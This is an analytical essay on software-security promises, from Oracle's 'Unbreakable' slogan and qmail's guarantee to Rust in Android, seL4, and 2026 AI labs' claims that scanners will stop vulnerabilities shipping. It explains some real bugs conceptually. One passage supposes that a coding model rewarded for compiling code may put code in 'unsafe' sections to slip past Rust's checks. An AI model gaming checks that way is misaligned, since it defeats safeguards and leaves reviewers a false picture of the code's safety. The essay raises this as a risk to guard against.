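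NGSSoftware, Litchfield's company, opened its paper on the flaws by stating that Oracle 9 "is breakable". In March the American coordination centre CERT/CC warned Oracle's customers about buffer overflows, insecure default settings and failures to enforce access controls in *CERT Advisory CA-2002-08 Multiple vulnerabilities in Oracle Servers* (2002). *Multiple Security Flaws Found in Oracle Servers* (Olavsrud, 2002) put the total number of flaws at nearly 20.

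Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, replied that the slogan "speaks to" fourteen independent security evaluations that the database server had passed, and to the company's commitment to secure development. But the slogan also covered the application server, where Litchfield found the first overflow. Passing the evaluations also didn't show that the database server was free of flaws.

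Davidson's better argument was that the slogan would force Oracle to live up to it. The slogan also attracted people who wanted to test it. The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers* reported Ellison's statement that attempts to hack the company's website had risen tenfold in seven weeks. A lab that promised flawless code should expect the same. The extra attention would expose flaws sooner, but it would also make the lab's code look worse than that of a rival that promised less. By 2003 Davidson accepted that absolute security was impossible and said "unbreakable" was about assurance, according to iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*.

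### Microsoft's change of priorities

In January 2002, while Oracle was still patching, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing". He told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted, but he did not promise to reduce flaws to any particular number.

Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and reviewed code. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle a permanent requirement. Under this process, developers had to work out how someone might attack each product, avoid a list of error-prone functions, run static analysis and pass a final security review before release.

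The process helped. Microsoft counted 119 vulnerabilities that became public in the first year of Windows XP, and 45% fewer, 66, in the first year of Windows Vista, which it developed under the new rules. People were probably also searching harder by 2007, so the real improvement may have been larger.

But Windows still shipped with serious flaws. Windows Server 2003 was the first version released after the two-month review. Three months later, Microsoft had to patch a critical flaw in both it and older versions, which the Blaster worm soon exploited on computers around the world. The mix of flaws hardly changed either. In 2019 the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller reported that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had patched in every year since 2006. Training, scanning and review had made programmers more careful, but the language they used still allowed the same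 mistakes.

### OpenBSD and what counts as a hole

OpenBSD's home page has one of the best-known security claims in software, that there have been "only two remote holes in the default install" in a very long time. This is far more precise than Oracle's slogan. It covers only attacks over a network against the few programs that OpenBSD runs by default. The developers' main method is to read their own code repeatedly to find mistakes.

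OpenBSD's developers have also corrected their claim when it turned out to be wrong. Until March 2007, they claimed one hole in almost ten years, as Lowe recalled in *Remotely Exploitable Flaw in OpenBSD Found* (2007). The timeline in Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) shows that the second hole almost wasn't counted. Core Security first demonstrated only that an attacker could use the bug to crash the machine, and OpenBSD treated it as a crash. OpenBSD counted it as a hole after Core Security showed that the same bug could give an attacker control.

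The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 falls on the other side of that line. It was in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that the code checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began. This was usually harmless, but if an attacker chose a starting point about two billion bytes away, OpenBSD's 32-bit arithmetic wrapped around, and the stretch seemed to begin both before the gap and after everything received so far. The code then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

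On 25 March 2026, OpenBSD released a patch for a problem in which invalid packets "could crash the kernel" (OpenBSD, 2026). It labelled the patch a "reliability fix", as heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* noted. OpenBSD did not change the claim on its home page.

This was a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because it let a stranger crash a machine without the owner's permission, but it wasn't a hole by OpenBSD's definition. The definition also excludes the 23-year-old flaw that OpenAI's models found, because an attacker needed an account on the machine to use it. On the website isopenbsdsecu.re, a critic asks how many local flaws, crashes and flaws in optional software the slogan omits. Guninski (2019), a security researcher, had asked a similar question on a mailing list after another company published flaws in OpenBSD's login checks.

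Still, the 2026 search was a fairly good result for OpenBSD. Anthropic ran its model on the system about a thousand times for under $20,000, and the worst bug it found caused a crash. The slogan is true and useful, as long as readers don't take it for a count of all vulnerabilities.

### qmail's paid guarantee

In 1995, the mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein began writing qmail, a program that sends and receives email for a whole organisation, because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular program of that kind. In March 1997, he promised $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current version of qmail. He gave the example of a hole that let one user take over another's account.

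Bernstein's *The qmail security guarantee* excluded attacks that only disabled the mail service, and problems outside qmail, such as bugs in the operating system. These limits were reasonable and public. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) raised the offer to $1,000 and summarized the promise: users can't exploit qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data.

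Daniel J. Bernstein had good reasons to be confident in qmail's security. Its final version, from June 1998, had about 125,000 words of code, compared with 232,000 in that year's Sendmail. He knew of four bugs in qmail's main releases, whereas Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds. He had split qmail into separate programs that treated one another as untrusted, and he avoided the standard C functions that are easy to misuse. In 2007 he concluded that limiting each program's privileges had not helped at all. He instead credited making few mistakes per line and writing few lines.

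In May 2005 Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. In several places, qmail stored the length of a text as a 32-bit number, so a text of more than about four billion characters could cause the same kind of overflow as the C example earlier. Bernstein rejected the report, arguing that the number could never get that large. "Nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process", he wrote, referring to the part of qmail that receives messages. In the 2007 paper, however, he called the problem the closest qmail had come to a security hole.

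The flaws were still in the code 15 years later, when the security company Qualys rediscovered them while auditing qmail and built a working attack on an ordinary installation. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) confirms that Bernstein had been right about the receiving program. Every package Qualys examined limited that program's memory, to about 7 megabytes in the version for Debian, a popular Linux system. But the program that delivers messages to users' mailboxes contained the same code, and none of the packages limited its memory. An attacker could run commands as almost any user on the machine by sending one enormous email, which is very close to Bernstein's own example of a hole.

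Bernstein replied that his web page had mentioned the assumption for many years. He said he ran every part of qmail with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. When Guninski asked whether he would now get the reward, Qualys answered that Bernstein considered this a flaw in the scripts that start qmail, not in qmail itself.

Solar Designer (2020), a veteran security researcher, checked whether users could have known about the limit. He searched the files that came with qmail for the word "limit" and found no warning that qmail needed one to be safe. The only mention was in Bernstein's rejection of the 2005 report. That rejection appeared eight years after the guarantee began and discussed only the receiving program. The qmail home page advertised that the length of a header line was "limited only by memory".

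Officially, nobody has ever claimed the reward. But an assumption can only excuse a flaw if the people who rely on the promise know about the assumption beforehand, and someone who carefully followed qmail's instructions would have been open to the attack. The flaw is also harder to excuse because the fix was small. Qualys added a few lines to qmail that refuse very large requests. Without them, everyone who packaged or installed the program had to know about the danger and set a limit separately.

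In Bernstein's defense, hardly any mail server in 1997 had enough memory for the attack, so the code became exploitable as computers gained memory. This is a little like encryption becoming insecure when someone finds a new attack, except that programmers in 1997 already knew that 32-bit numbers wrap around. Even if the guarantee failed, one known remote attack in 23 years is a remarkable record, given that Sendmail had fourteen announced security holes in 1996 and 1997 alone.

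The guarantee also came to cover less and less of the code people ran. Bernstein released no new version after 1998, so users who wanted modern encryption or spam filtering had to add other people's code. In 2026 the security company Calif used an AI system to audit a popular modified version, and in 101 minutes it found a serious flaw in a feature added in 2024 (*We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail. It found a RCE*). The feature pasted a name supplied by a stranger's server into a command, the same mistake as in the SQL example. Bernstein's own code did not contribute to the flaw. He kept his record partly by not writing any more code, which an AI lab that sells a coding model can't do.

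### Flaws that have been preventable for decades

Jack Cable runs Corridor, which sells tools for securing AI-written code. Cable previously worked on Secure by Design, a programme at the American cybersecurity agency CISA that urged software makers to prevent common flaws instead of leaving customers to deal with them. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) showed engineers a list of the types of flaw that attackers exploit most. Programmers have known about nearly all of them, and how to prevent them on a large scale, for decades. Buffer overflows came second. Cable estimates that memory-safe languages would prevent 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in memory-unsafe languages.

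AI strengthens the argument for ruling out whole types of flaw. Cable observed that almost every flaw the latest models find belongs to a familiar type, even when the flaw itself is new. A company that rules out a type therefore also rules out the examples that no model has found yet.

The percentages probably overstate how much harm eliminating memory errors would prevent, because attackers would put more effort into the remaining types of flaw. Their work would still be harder, since a memory error often gives them complete control of a program, while a missing ownership check may reveal only one company's invoices.

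### Android and memory errors

Google has the best results in reducing memory-safety flaws as a class. Around 2019 it began shifting new Android code to memory-safe languages, mainly Rust, without rewriting the old code.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

Cable cites the figures for 2019 and 2022, which cover flaws of high and critical severity. The 2024 figure comes from a Google post from September of that year, and the latest comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 by Google's count, so the share did not fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

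Progress was this fast because developers also kept finding and fixing memory errors in the old code, while the new code added very few. Google has cautioned that the correlation alone doesn't prove that the change of language caused the improvement, but the difference in vulnerability rates between the languages makes this much more likely. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

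One flaw is too few to give an exact rate, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if the Rust code had 50 such flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

The one flaw, a buffer overflow, was in code where the guarantee does not hold. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which an operating system needs to control hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such sections, including the code with this flaw. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, the part of the system that hands out memory, would have turned an attack into a crash anyway. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar flaw that was in released software. Mythos Preview found it in an unsafe section of a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart and is otherwise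 written in a memory-safe language.

Android still has vulnerabilities. Its November 2026 update fixed more than 200, including a critical one that let attackers run code without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw, and AI tools have made people better at finding every kind.

### The proof of seL4

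In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia made one of the strongest promises in software security when they published a machine-checked proof about seL4, a very small operating-system kernel whose main purpose is to keep programs apart. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a mathematical specification requires for every possible input, so the C code has no buffer overflows and never crashes. Later proofs showed that the specification prevents one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. For some processors, they also showed that the compiled program matches the C code.

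The original proof assumed that the compiler worked correctly, along with the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language (instructions written directly for the processor). In 2018 researchers showed that the hardware assumption was false for many Intel processors, which had a defect called Meltdown that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4 was exposed on those processors, as other systems were, and its developers had to add a defence. The proof was still valid, because it applied only to hardware that worked correctly.

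This resembles Bernstein's defence of qmail, except that Klein and colleagues published their assumptions with the proof, so a customer could check them before relying on it. Bernstein's assumption about memory became known only after somebody challenged it.

The method did not spread because it took too much labor. The project took about 20 person-years, or more than two for every thousand lines of C. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. Models now write much of this kind of proof, so the old rate is no longer a good guide, but it is as hard as ever for a program's owners to agree on what the specification should be.

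### Why prevention did not spread

In May 2024 CISA launched a voluntary pledge to encourage software makers to prevent vulnerabilities. Sixty-eight companies signed it at the launch, and more than 200 eventually did. One of its seven goals was to significantly and measurably reduce at least one type of vulnerability across a company's products within a year. Other goals covered default passwords, patches, accurate CVE entries and multi-factor authentication.

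Some signers reported solid results. Amazon's cloud division announced that customers had turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. That protects against stolen passwords but doesn't reduce the number of flaws in the code. Google, another signer, could cite Android, where the decline in flaws had begun years earlier. Each company chose its own measures and nobody audited them, so the reports can't be combined into an overall figure for flaws prevented.

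Incentives, rather than a lack of knowledge, seem to explain why companies needed a pledge at all. Buyers can't see the work that prevents flaws, and if they can't tell careful work from a slogan, the slogan is cheaper. The Register quoted Tim Mullen, a critic of Oracle, on the reportedly high number of businesses that bought Oracle's products because of the "Unbreakable" campaign, even though those products had about as many flaws as other major products. A company also pays to rewrite its own software, while its customers bear most of the cost of a break-in.

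Bernstein argued in 2007 that people like to chase attackers because it is satisfying to watch yesterday's attack fail, even though this doesn't change the habits that produced the flaw. He also complained that programmers reject safer methods as too slow without measuring their speed.

Android's experience suggests how to overcome this. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Developers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Rust saved Google's programmers time, which gave them a reason to use it even if they didn't care about security. Cable, who said "Acceleration is always going to win out," doubts that companies will accept anything that slows them down.

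SQL injection persists because the unsafe code still works. A programmer who has never heard of the danger, or forgets it once, gets no error message. Extra effort doesn't explain the problem, since using a placeholder takes no longer than pasting text into the query.

### Does the promise need to be narrow?

A slightly different rule fits these cases better than the rule that promises about one type of flaw succeed and promises about all flaws fail.

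| Promise | What it covered | What enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Every attack | Outside evaluations | Nearly 20 flaws public within four months |
| Microsoft | Security in general, no target | Training, scanning and review | 45% fewer flaws in Vista's first year than in XP's |
| OpenBSD | Remote holes in the default install | Repeated code reading | Two exceptions |
| qmail | Theft or corruption of users' data | One programmer's methods | One known remote attack in 23 years |
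| Rust in Android | Memory errors in new code | The compiler | One near miss in 5 million lines |
| seL4 | Any departure from the specification | A proof checker | Held wherever the assumptions did |

OpenBSD's narrow promise had exceptions, while seL4's broad one held. Both seL4 and Android's Rust code rely on a tool that rejects code that breaks the rule, whoever wrote it. A narrow promise helps mostly because it makes such a tool practical. A compiler can check memory use in millions of lines with very little effort, whereas checking everything about the tiny seL4 kernel took 20 person-years.

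Six famous cases can't establish a rule, and Google has far more money for security than most companies. The comparison between Microsoft and Android is more persuasive. Microsoft and Google both had huge amounts of C and C++, capable security teams and good scanners. Memory errors stayed at about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities through more than a decade of training and review. In Android, they fell from 76% of vulnerabilities to below 20% within six years of the move to safer languages. The products differ in many ways, but it is hard to think of another difference that would affect memory errors so much more than other flaws.

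A tool also has to be compulsory to eliminate a type of vulnerability. Web programmers have been able to use placeholders in SQL queries for decades, but SQL injection was still among the most common vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue in 2025.

### Where AI could break the pattern

Enforcement could become much cheaper when AI writes the code. Cable wants companies to rewrite critical open-source libraries in Rust once, instead of repeatedly paying to find and patch their flaws. Few could afford to do this until recently, but a model can now do much of the translation. Judging by Google's figures, the rewritten libraries would probably have very few memory errors. They might well have new logic errors, because old code contains many small fixes whose purpose nobody wrote down.

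A model could also weaken the enforcement. If its training rewards code that compiles, it may use unsafe sections as the quickest way past the Rust compiler's errors. Vander Stoep thinks these sections have caused so little trouble in Android partly because people give them extra scrutiny. That scrutiny is possible when they make up 4% of the code, but it would be much harder if agents wrote ten times as much code and put 20% of it in unsafe sections. A project can prevent this by rejecting any new unsafe section that a person hasn't approved.

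Another danger is that the remaining flaws will be of kinds that a compiler can't catch. Cable reports that the mistakes AI makes in customers' code are increasingly about who may do what under a company's own rules, and less often simple one-line errors. Cable also mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly introduced a flaw into a financial program on a blockchain, which cost the program's owners a couple of million dollars. A lab could keep a promise about memory errors while flaws like these caused most of the remaining harm.

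The most hopeful possibility is that the labs won't need a separate tool for every type of flaw. Bernstein's methods worked without one, but they never spread because they depended on an unusually careful programmer who was willing to leave features out, and companies couldn't hire many people like him. A model that wrote code as carefully as Bernstein could do so for everyone at once. Current models fall far short of that in tests, and they tend to write more code, whereas Bernstein wrote less. A model's assumptions would also spread widely. If its code relied, as Bernstein's did, on nobody giving a mail program gigabytes of memory, the same flaw would turn up in every mail program it wrote.

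## How security practitioners judge the labs' promises

Jason Clinton made the boldest statement from either lab in the conference programme abstract for his June 2026 keynote. Trade press reports of the talk mentioned a "permanent defender advantage", but he had written in the abstract that "We are 2–5 years from a world where software stops shipping security bugs" (Clinton, 2026). He expected this because every company's CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases code changes, would run a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

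This claim is still about what reaches users, not what models write, but it covers all software and has a date, between June 2028 and June 2031. *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (2026) puts it more strongly on one slide: "Software with vulnerabilities can no longer be released". The one exception on that slide is that critical infrastructure and the systems that run industrial equipment will take longer.

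Many people who work in software security agree that AI has become very good at finding flaws, but they are less sure that this will lead to software without flaws.

### A year of AI reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl. His team received 185 security reports in 2025, and fewer than 5% described real security problems, according to Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). Stenberg was convinced that AI had written the bogus reports, and he stopped paying rewards for reports.

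Newer models changed this within months. By April 2026, about one report in ten described a vulnerability, and most of the rest described other real bugs. The team fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026 than in either 2024 or 2025.

Stenberg was less impressed by Mythos Preview itself. It scanned 178,000 lines of curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and its severity was low. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* reported that he called the model "a bit better" than its predecessors and the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

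On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company Aisle then ran its own AI system on the code and found six flaws that received CVE numbers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November, rating one as medium severity and 44 as low.

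The November scan may have used a different model or searched for longer, and curl's code had changed since August. Many of the 45 may also not be vulnerabilities, since curl's maintainers have rejected more than half of the scanner's published reports, by VulnCheck's count. But Aisle's six alone show the problem with Clinton's forecast, because a pipeline that released whatever Mythos and Codex Security had passed would have released curl in August with at least six vulnerabilities.

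By October about ten reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. The project now asks people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone can help with them.

### AI as an author of code

Stenberg rates AI lower at writing code than at finding flaws in it. In slides for the open-source conference FOSDEM in early 2026, he wrote that he was "not impressed" by AI-powered editors and that curl did not officially use AI to write code. He thought AI reviewers found mistakes "pretty well", but he considered good tests more important.

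In a weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in code changes made with AI. He didn't mind this if the changes were good, but the quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open changes at once, whether or not they use AI.

These changes come from volunteers using whatever model they like, so they are weak evidence of what the best model could write for an expert. They are better evidence of what people produce with models across the internet, where a lab can't choose who uses its model or how carefully.

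Stenberg also distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities. In the October slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he wrote that "AI is great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Logic bugs, such as the invoice page's missing ownership check, break unwritten rules for how a program should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

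In *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026), Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether software is getting close to having no bugs. If tools can find almost everything, he argued, newly reported vulnerabilities should soon be ones introduced very recently, and the number of bugs left to fix should fall rapidly.

Judging the forecast requires both the number of vulnerabilities and their age. If a project publishes 40 vulnerabilities in a year, with a median age of eight years, its developers are still clearing out old mistakes. If it publishes 40 the next year with a median age of three weeks, the old ones have probably nearly run out, but people or models are still introducing new ones. Clinton's forecast would be coming true only if the number of recently introduced flaws also fell towards zero. By contrast, the median age of newly catalogued flaws in the Linux kernel has recently risen.

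### Other practitioners' hopes and doubts

Ed Skoudis runs Counter Hack, a company that tests clients' security by trying to break in. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, he told IT Brew that it was a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities," meaning old flaws, before attackers had equally good models.

Alex Stamos, who ran security at Yahoo and Facebook and is now chief security officer at Cable's company, Corridor, said that language models had overtaken people at finding bugs. He added that an attacker still has to turn a bug into a working attack. The leading labs try to stop their models from helping with this, but anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

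Bruce Schneier and his co-writers argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI capable of hacking on its own will not create a "permanent asymmetry between offense and defense", and that the result will be more nuanced.

Clinton's abstract gives a reason to agree. In it, Clinton warns that the advantage would invert overnight if the weights of a Mythos-class model leaked. But if software had no security bugs, a thief with the weights would find nothing to attack. The warning makes sense only if a lot of flawed software is still in use, such as old programs and the infrastructure that Clinton expects to take longer. The advantage is also hard to call permanent if it depends on keeping the weights secret.

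Anthropic (2026) was more sober about its progress in October 2026, when it launched a programme to protect infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

These opinions come from people who spoke to reporters or write in public, so they may not be typical. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, surveyed hackers in the summer of 2025. Nearly 60% of respondents were using AI, learning to use it or learning to audit it. This shows how quickly researchers took up the tools, but not whether they would trust a promise about new code.

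### Successes without failure rates

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that outside experts checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them, but it had not said how often the model's unfiltered findings were false alarms. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and for rules requiring labs to publish overall performance figures.

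Anthropic has since answered part of this by reporting that about 90% of the serious findings that people checked were real. But this figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, gives similar success rates for companies that use Claude to search their code. The written version warns that these rates don't measure the share of all vulnerabilities found.

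A scanner can be right about most of the problems it reports and still miss most of a program's flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a scanner reports ten problems, nine of them real. 90% of its reports are correct, but it has missed 91 flaws.

OpenAI's June post also omits how many flaws people later found in code that Codex Security had passed, though it says the tool had scanned more than 30 million code changes in more than 30,000 codebases.

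A lab could fairly reply that nobody can count flaws that nobody has found. But it can estimate them by having two tools search the same code separately, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice. If the first tool finds A flaws, the second finds B, and both find C of the same ones, the estimated total is:

total ≈ A × B / C

If one tool finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Together the tools have found 70, so about 30 remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the tools don't share weaknesses. But both tools tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so more than 30 flaws probably remain. Even a low estimate would be more useful to a customer than none.

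### Selling both the writer and the scanner

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a model that writes code and a tool that looks for flaws in it. If customers pay for each use, the company earns money when its model writes a flaw, when its scanner finds it and when the model repairs it. A critic can reasonably question whether such a company would try hard to build a model whose code needs no scanning.

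Park and Shih (2026), who invest in security companies, argue in *Margin of Safety #45* that Anthropic's real business is selling the use of Claude, and that it offers code security partly to reassure hesitant buyers. On this view, insecure code costs the lab more than it brings in. Suppose a lab makes $100 a month from each programmer who uses its coding model and another $10 from scanning. Flawless code might cost it the $10, but a reputation for insecure code would cost it more if it drove away more than about 9% of customers. On a fixed monthly plan, every extra repair also uses the lab's computers without bringing in any revenue.

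This reply works only if customers can tell whose code is less secure, and mostly they can't. There is no evidence that any lab leaves flaws in on purpose. It is more likely that a lab puts more effort into finding flaws than into preventing them, because finding them makes for impressive announcements and nobody notices prevention. A customer can protect itself by using another company's scanner.

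Many of the critics also have products to sell. Snyk's *Claude Code Security* (2026) argues that companies still need checks that give the same answer every time, and Snyk sells such checks. Veracode's *OpenAI’s Cyber Threat Warning* says that AI-written code makes it urgent to close a "verification gap", which Veracode's scanner is meant to close. Underhill's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs accused Anthropic of exaggerating and said that its models had flagged code that earlier lines had already made safe.

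None of this makes them wrong, but a claim is stronger when somebody without a product to sell confirms it. For example, Fort's article advertises Aisle's system, but Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that the company has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Another objection is that new flaws aren't what harms most people. Daniel Blackford, who leads threat research at the security company Proofpoint, said in April that ordinary users should be "way more worried about not giving their password away" than about Mythos. A model that wrote perfect code wouldn't stop anyone from typing a password into a fake website.

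Aspen Digital reports that exploiting software vulnerabilities is now the most common way for attackers to get into organisations' systems. It also cites Zero Day Clock, a tracker that puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack at less than a day.

Both statements can be true, since Blackford was talking about individuals and Aspen Digital about breaches. But attackers can also exploit old flaws, or flaws that have a fix the victim hasn't installed. Better new code would still leave future attackers fewer flaws to exploit, though the objection is a good reason to expect that benefit to come slowly.

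### Who answers for a flaw

Labs and their critics often agree that people must answer for the code they release. "We stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans," Stenberg wrote about curl. Clinton wrote that human accountability is still central at Anthropic and that the company's code does not all "come out perfect".

This is a sensible way to run a project, as long as a flaw still counts against the model that wrote it, even if a person approved the code.

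Contracts and laws mostly concern the responsibility of the people and companies that release code. An open-source project typically guarantees nothing, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop*. But he and a few colleagues sell support for curl, and their contracts require them to provide secure releases no matter who wrote a faulty line.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 did not guarantee that a model's output would be free of errors. Both companies offered to defend customers against claims that the output infringed copyright, but not against claims over security flaws. A lab that is confident its future models will not introduce security bugs could extend the offer to cover them.

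In the European Union, two laws put most of the responsibility on the company that sells the finished product. Suppose Claude wrote the software for a home security camera. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements start to apply on 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must sell the camera without known exploitable vulnerabilities and deal with new ones for as long as it supports the product. It can't escape these duties by showing that Claude wrote the code. A lab has the same duties for software products that it sells itself.

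The revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defect in the camera injures its owner, damages their property or destroys their personal data, the owner can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. But under the directive's introductory notes, "mere source code" is information and not a product, so a lab could argue that the code its model wrote is not a component it supplied, and courts have not yet settled this. Businesses also can't use the directive to recover their financial losses, so a shop that lost customers because its invoice page leaked would have to rely on its contract with the lab.

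### Six questions for two statements

These objections suggest questions a customer should ask before relying on a promise. The table applies these questions to OpenAI's June sentence about "automatically preventing new vulnerabilities from ever reaching production" and to Clinton's abstract.

| Question | OpenAI, June 2026 | Clinton, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws? | All new vulnerabilities | All security bugs |
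| Whose code? | Whatever the customer scans | Everyone's, with infrastructure later |
| By when? | No date, for a tool released that day | Between June 2028 and June 2031 |
| Who counts? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compared with what? | Nothing, but "ever" implies zero | Nothing, but "stops" implies zero |
| What does the lab owe if it fails? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

Whether a lab keeps its promise could depend on which flaws the promise covers. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of the reports curl has received in the last few years were quickly judged below high severity. A promise limited to high and critical flaws would exclude all 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November.

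The choice of code matters because models do best on software that resembles their training data. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to be weakest on medical devices, regional banking software and industrial control systems. A good result on browsers and popular open-source projects would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles medical devices.

Clinton's forecast is easier to test than OpenAI's sentence because it has dates. Clinton predicts that software will stop shipping with security bugs because every pipeline will run a Mythos-class model. But if software still shipped with such bugs in 2031, Clinton could reply that some pipelines had never adopted one. A fair test would include only companies that had adopted a Mythos-class model.

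A scanner that caught half of new flaws would easily beat the baseline, Clinton's 2025 guess for human review, but it would almost immediately fail to meet the "ever" in OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI's sentence could become a claim that evidence could refute:

> An outside auditor will choose 200 customers that scan every code change with Codex Security in the first half of 2027. The auditor will count the serious flaws that those changes introduced, including any found within a year of release. Codex Security will have reported at least 95% of them before release.

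If the scanner reported 1,000 real serious flaws before release, the 95% claim would be true as long as it had missed no more than 52 others. If it had missed 80, the rate would be 92.6% and the claim would be false. Reported flaws count even if the customer ignored the warning, because the scanner still found them. This rate would still somewhat overstate the scanner's performance, since many vulnerabilities take longer than a year to find. OpenAI could promise a lower figure, and customers would learn more even from a promise of 70% than they did from the June sentence.

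Clinton's forecast needs a deadline, a sample and somebody to do the counting:

> In 2027 an independent group will choose 100 widely used programs whose makers check every change with a Mythos-class model. At least 95 of them will have no serious flaw in new code released in the year to June 2031. The group will keep searching for flaws in that code until June 2032.

Six programs with one serious new flaw each would disprove Clinton's forecast. The group could publish the same count every year from 2028 to show the trend before 2032. It should also use the same tools to search the code that those programs added in 2025. If 40 of the 100 programs had no serious new flaws in 2025 and 80 had none in 2031, the forecast would have failed, but AI might still have made new software much safer.

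Neither version specifies what the lab would owe. The simplest penalty would be to make the lab pay a reward, like the one Bernstein offered for qmail, to anyone who finds a serious flaw in code that its scanner had passed. At $10,000 each, the 80 missed flaws in the first example would cost OpenAI $800,000. The reward would also give outsiders a reason to look for missed flaws. The auditor, rather than the lab, should decide which flaws count.
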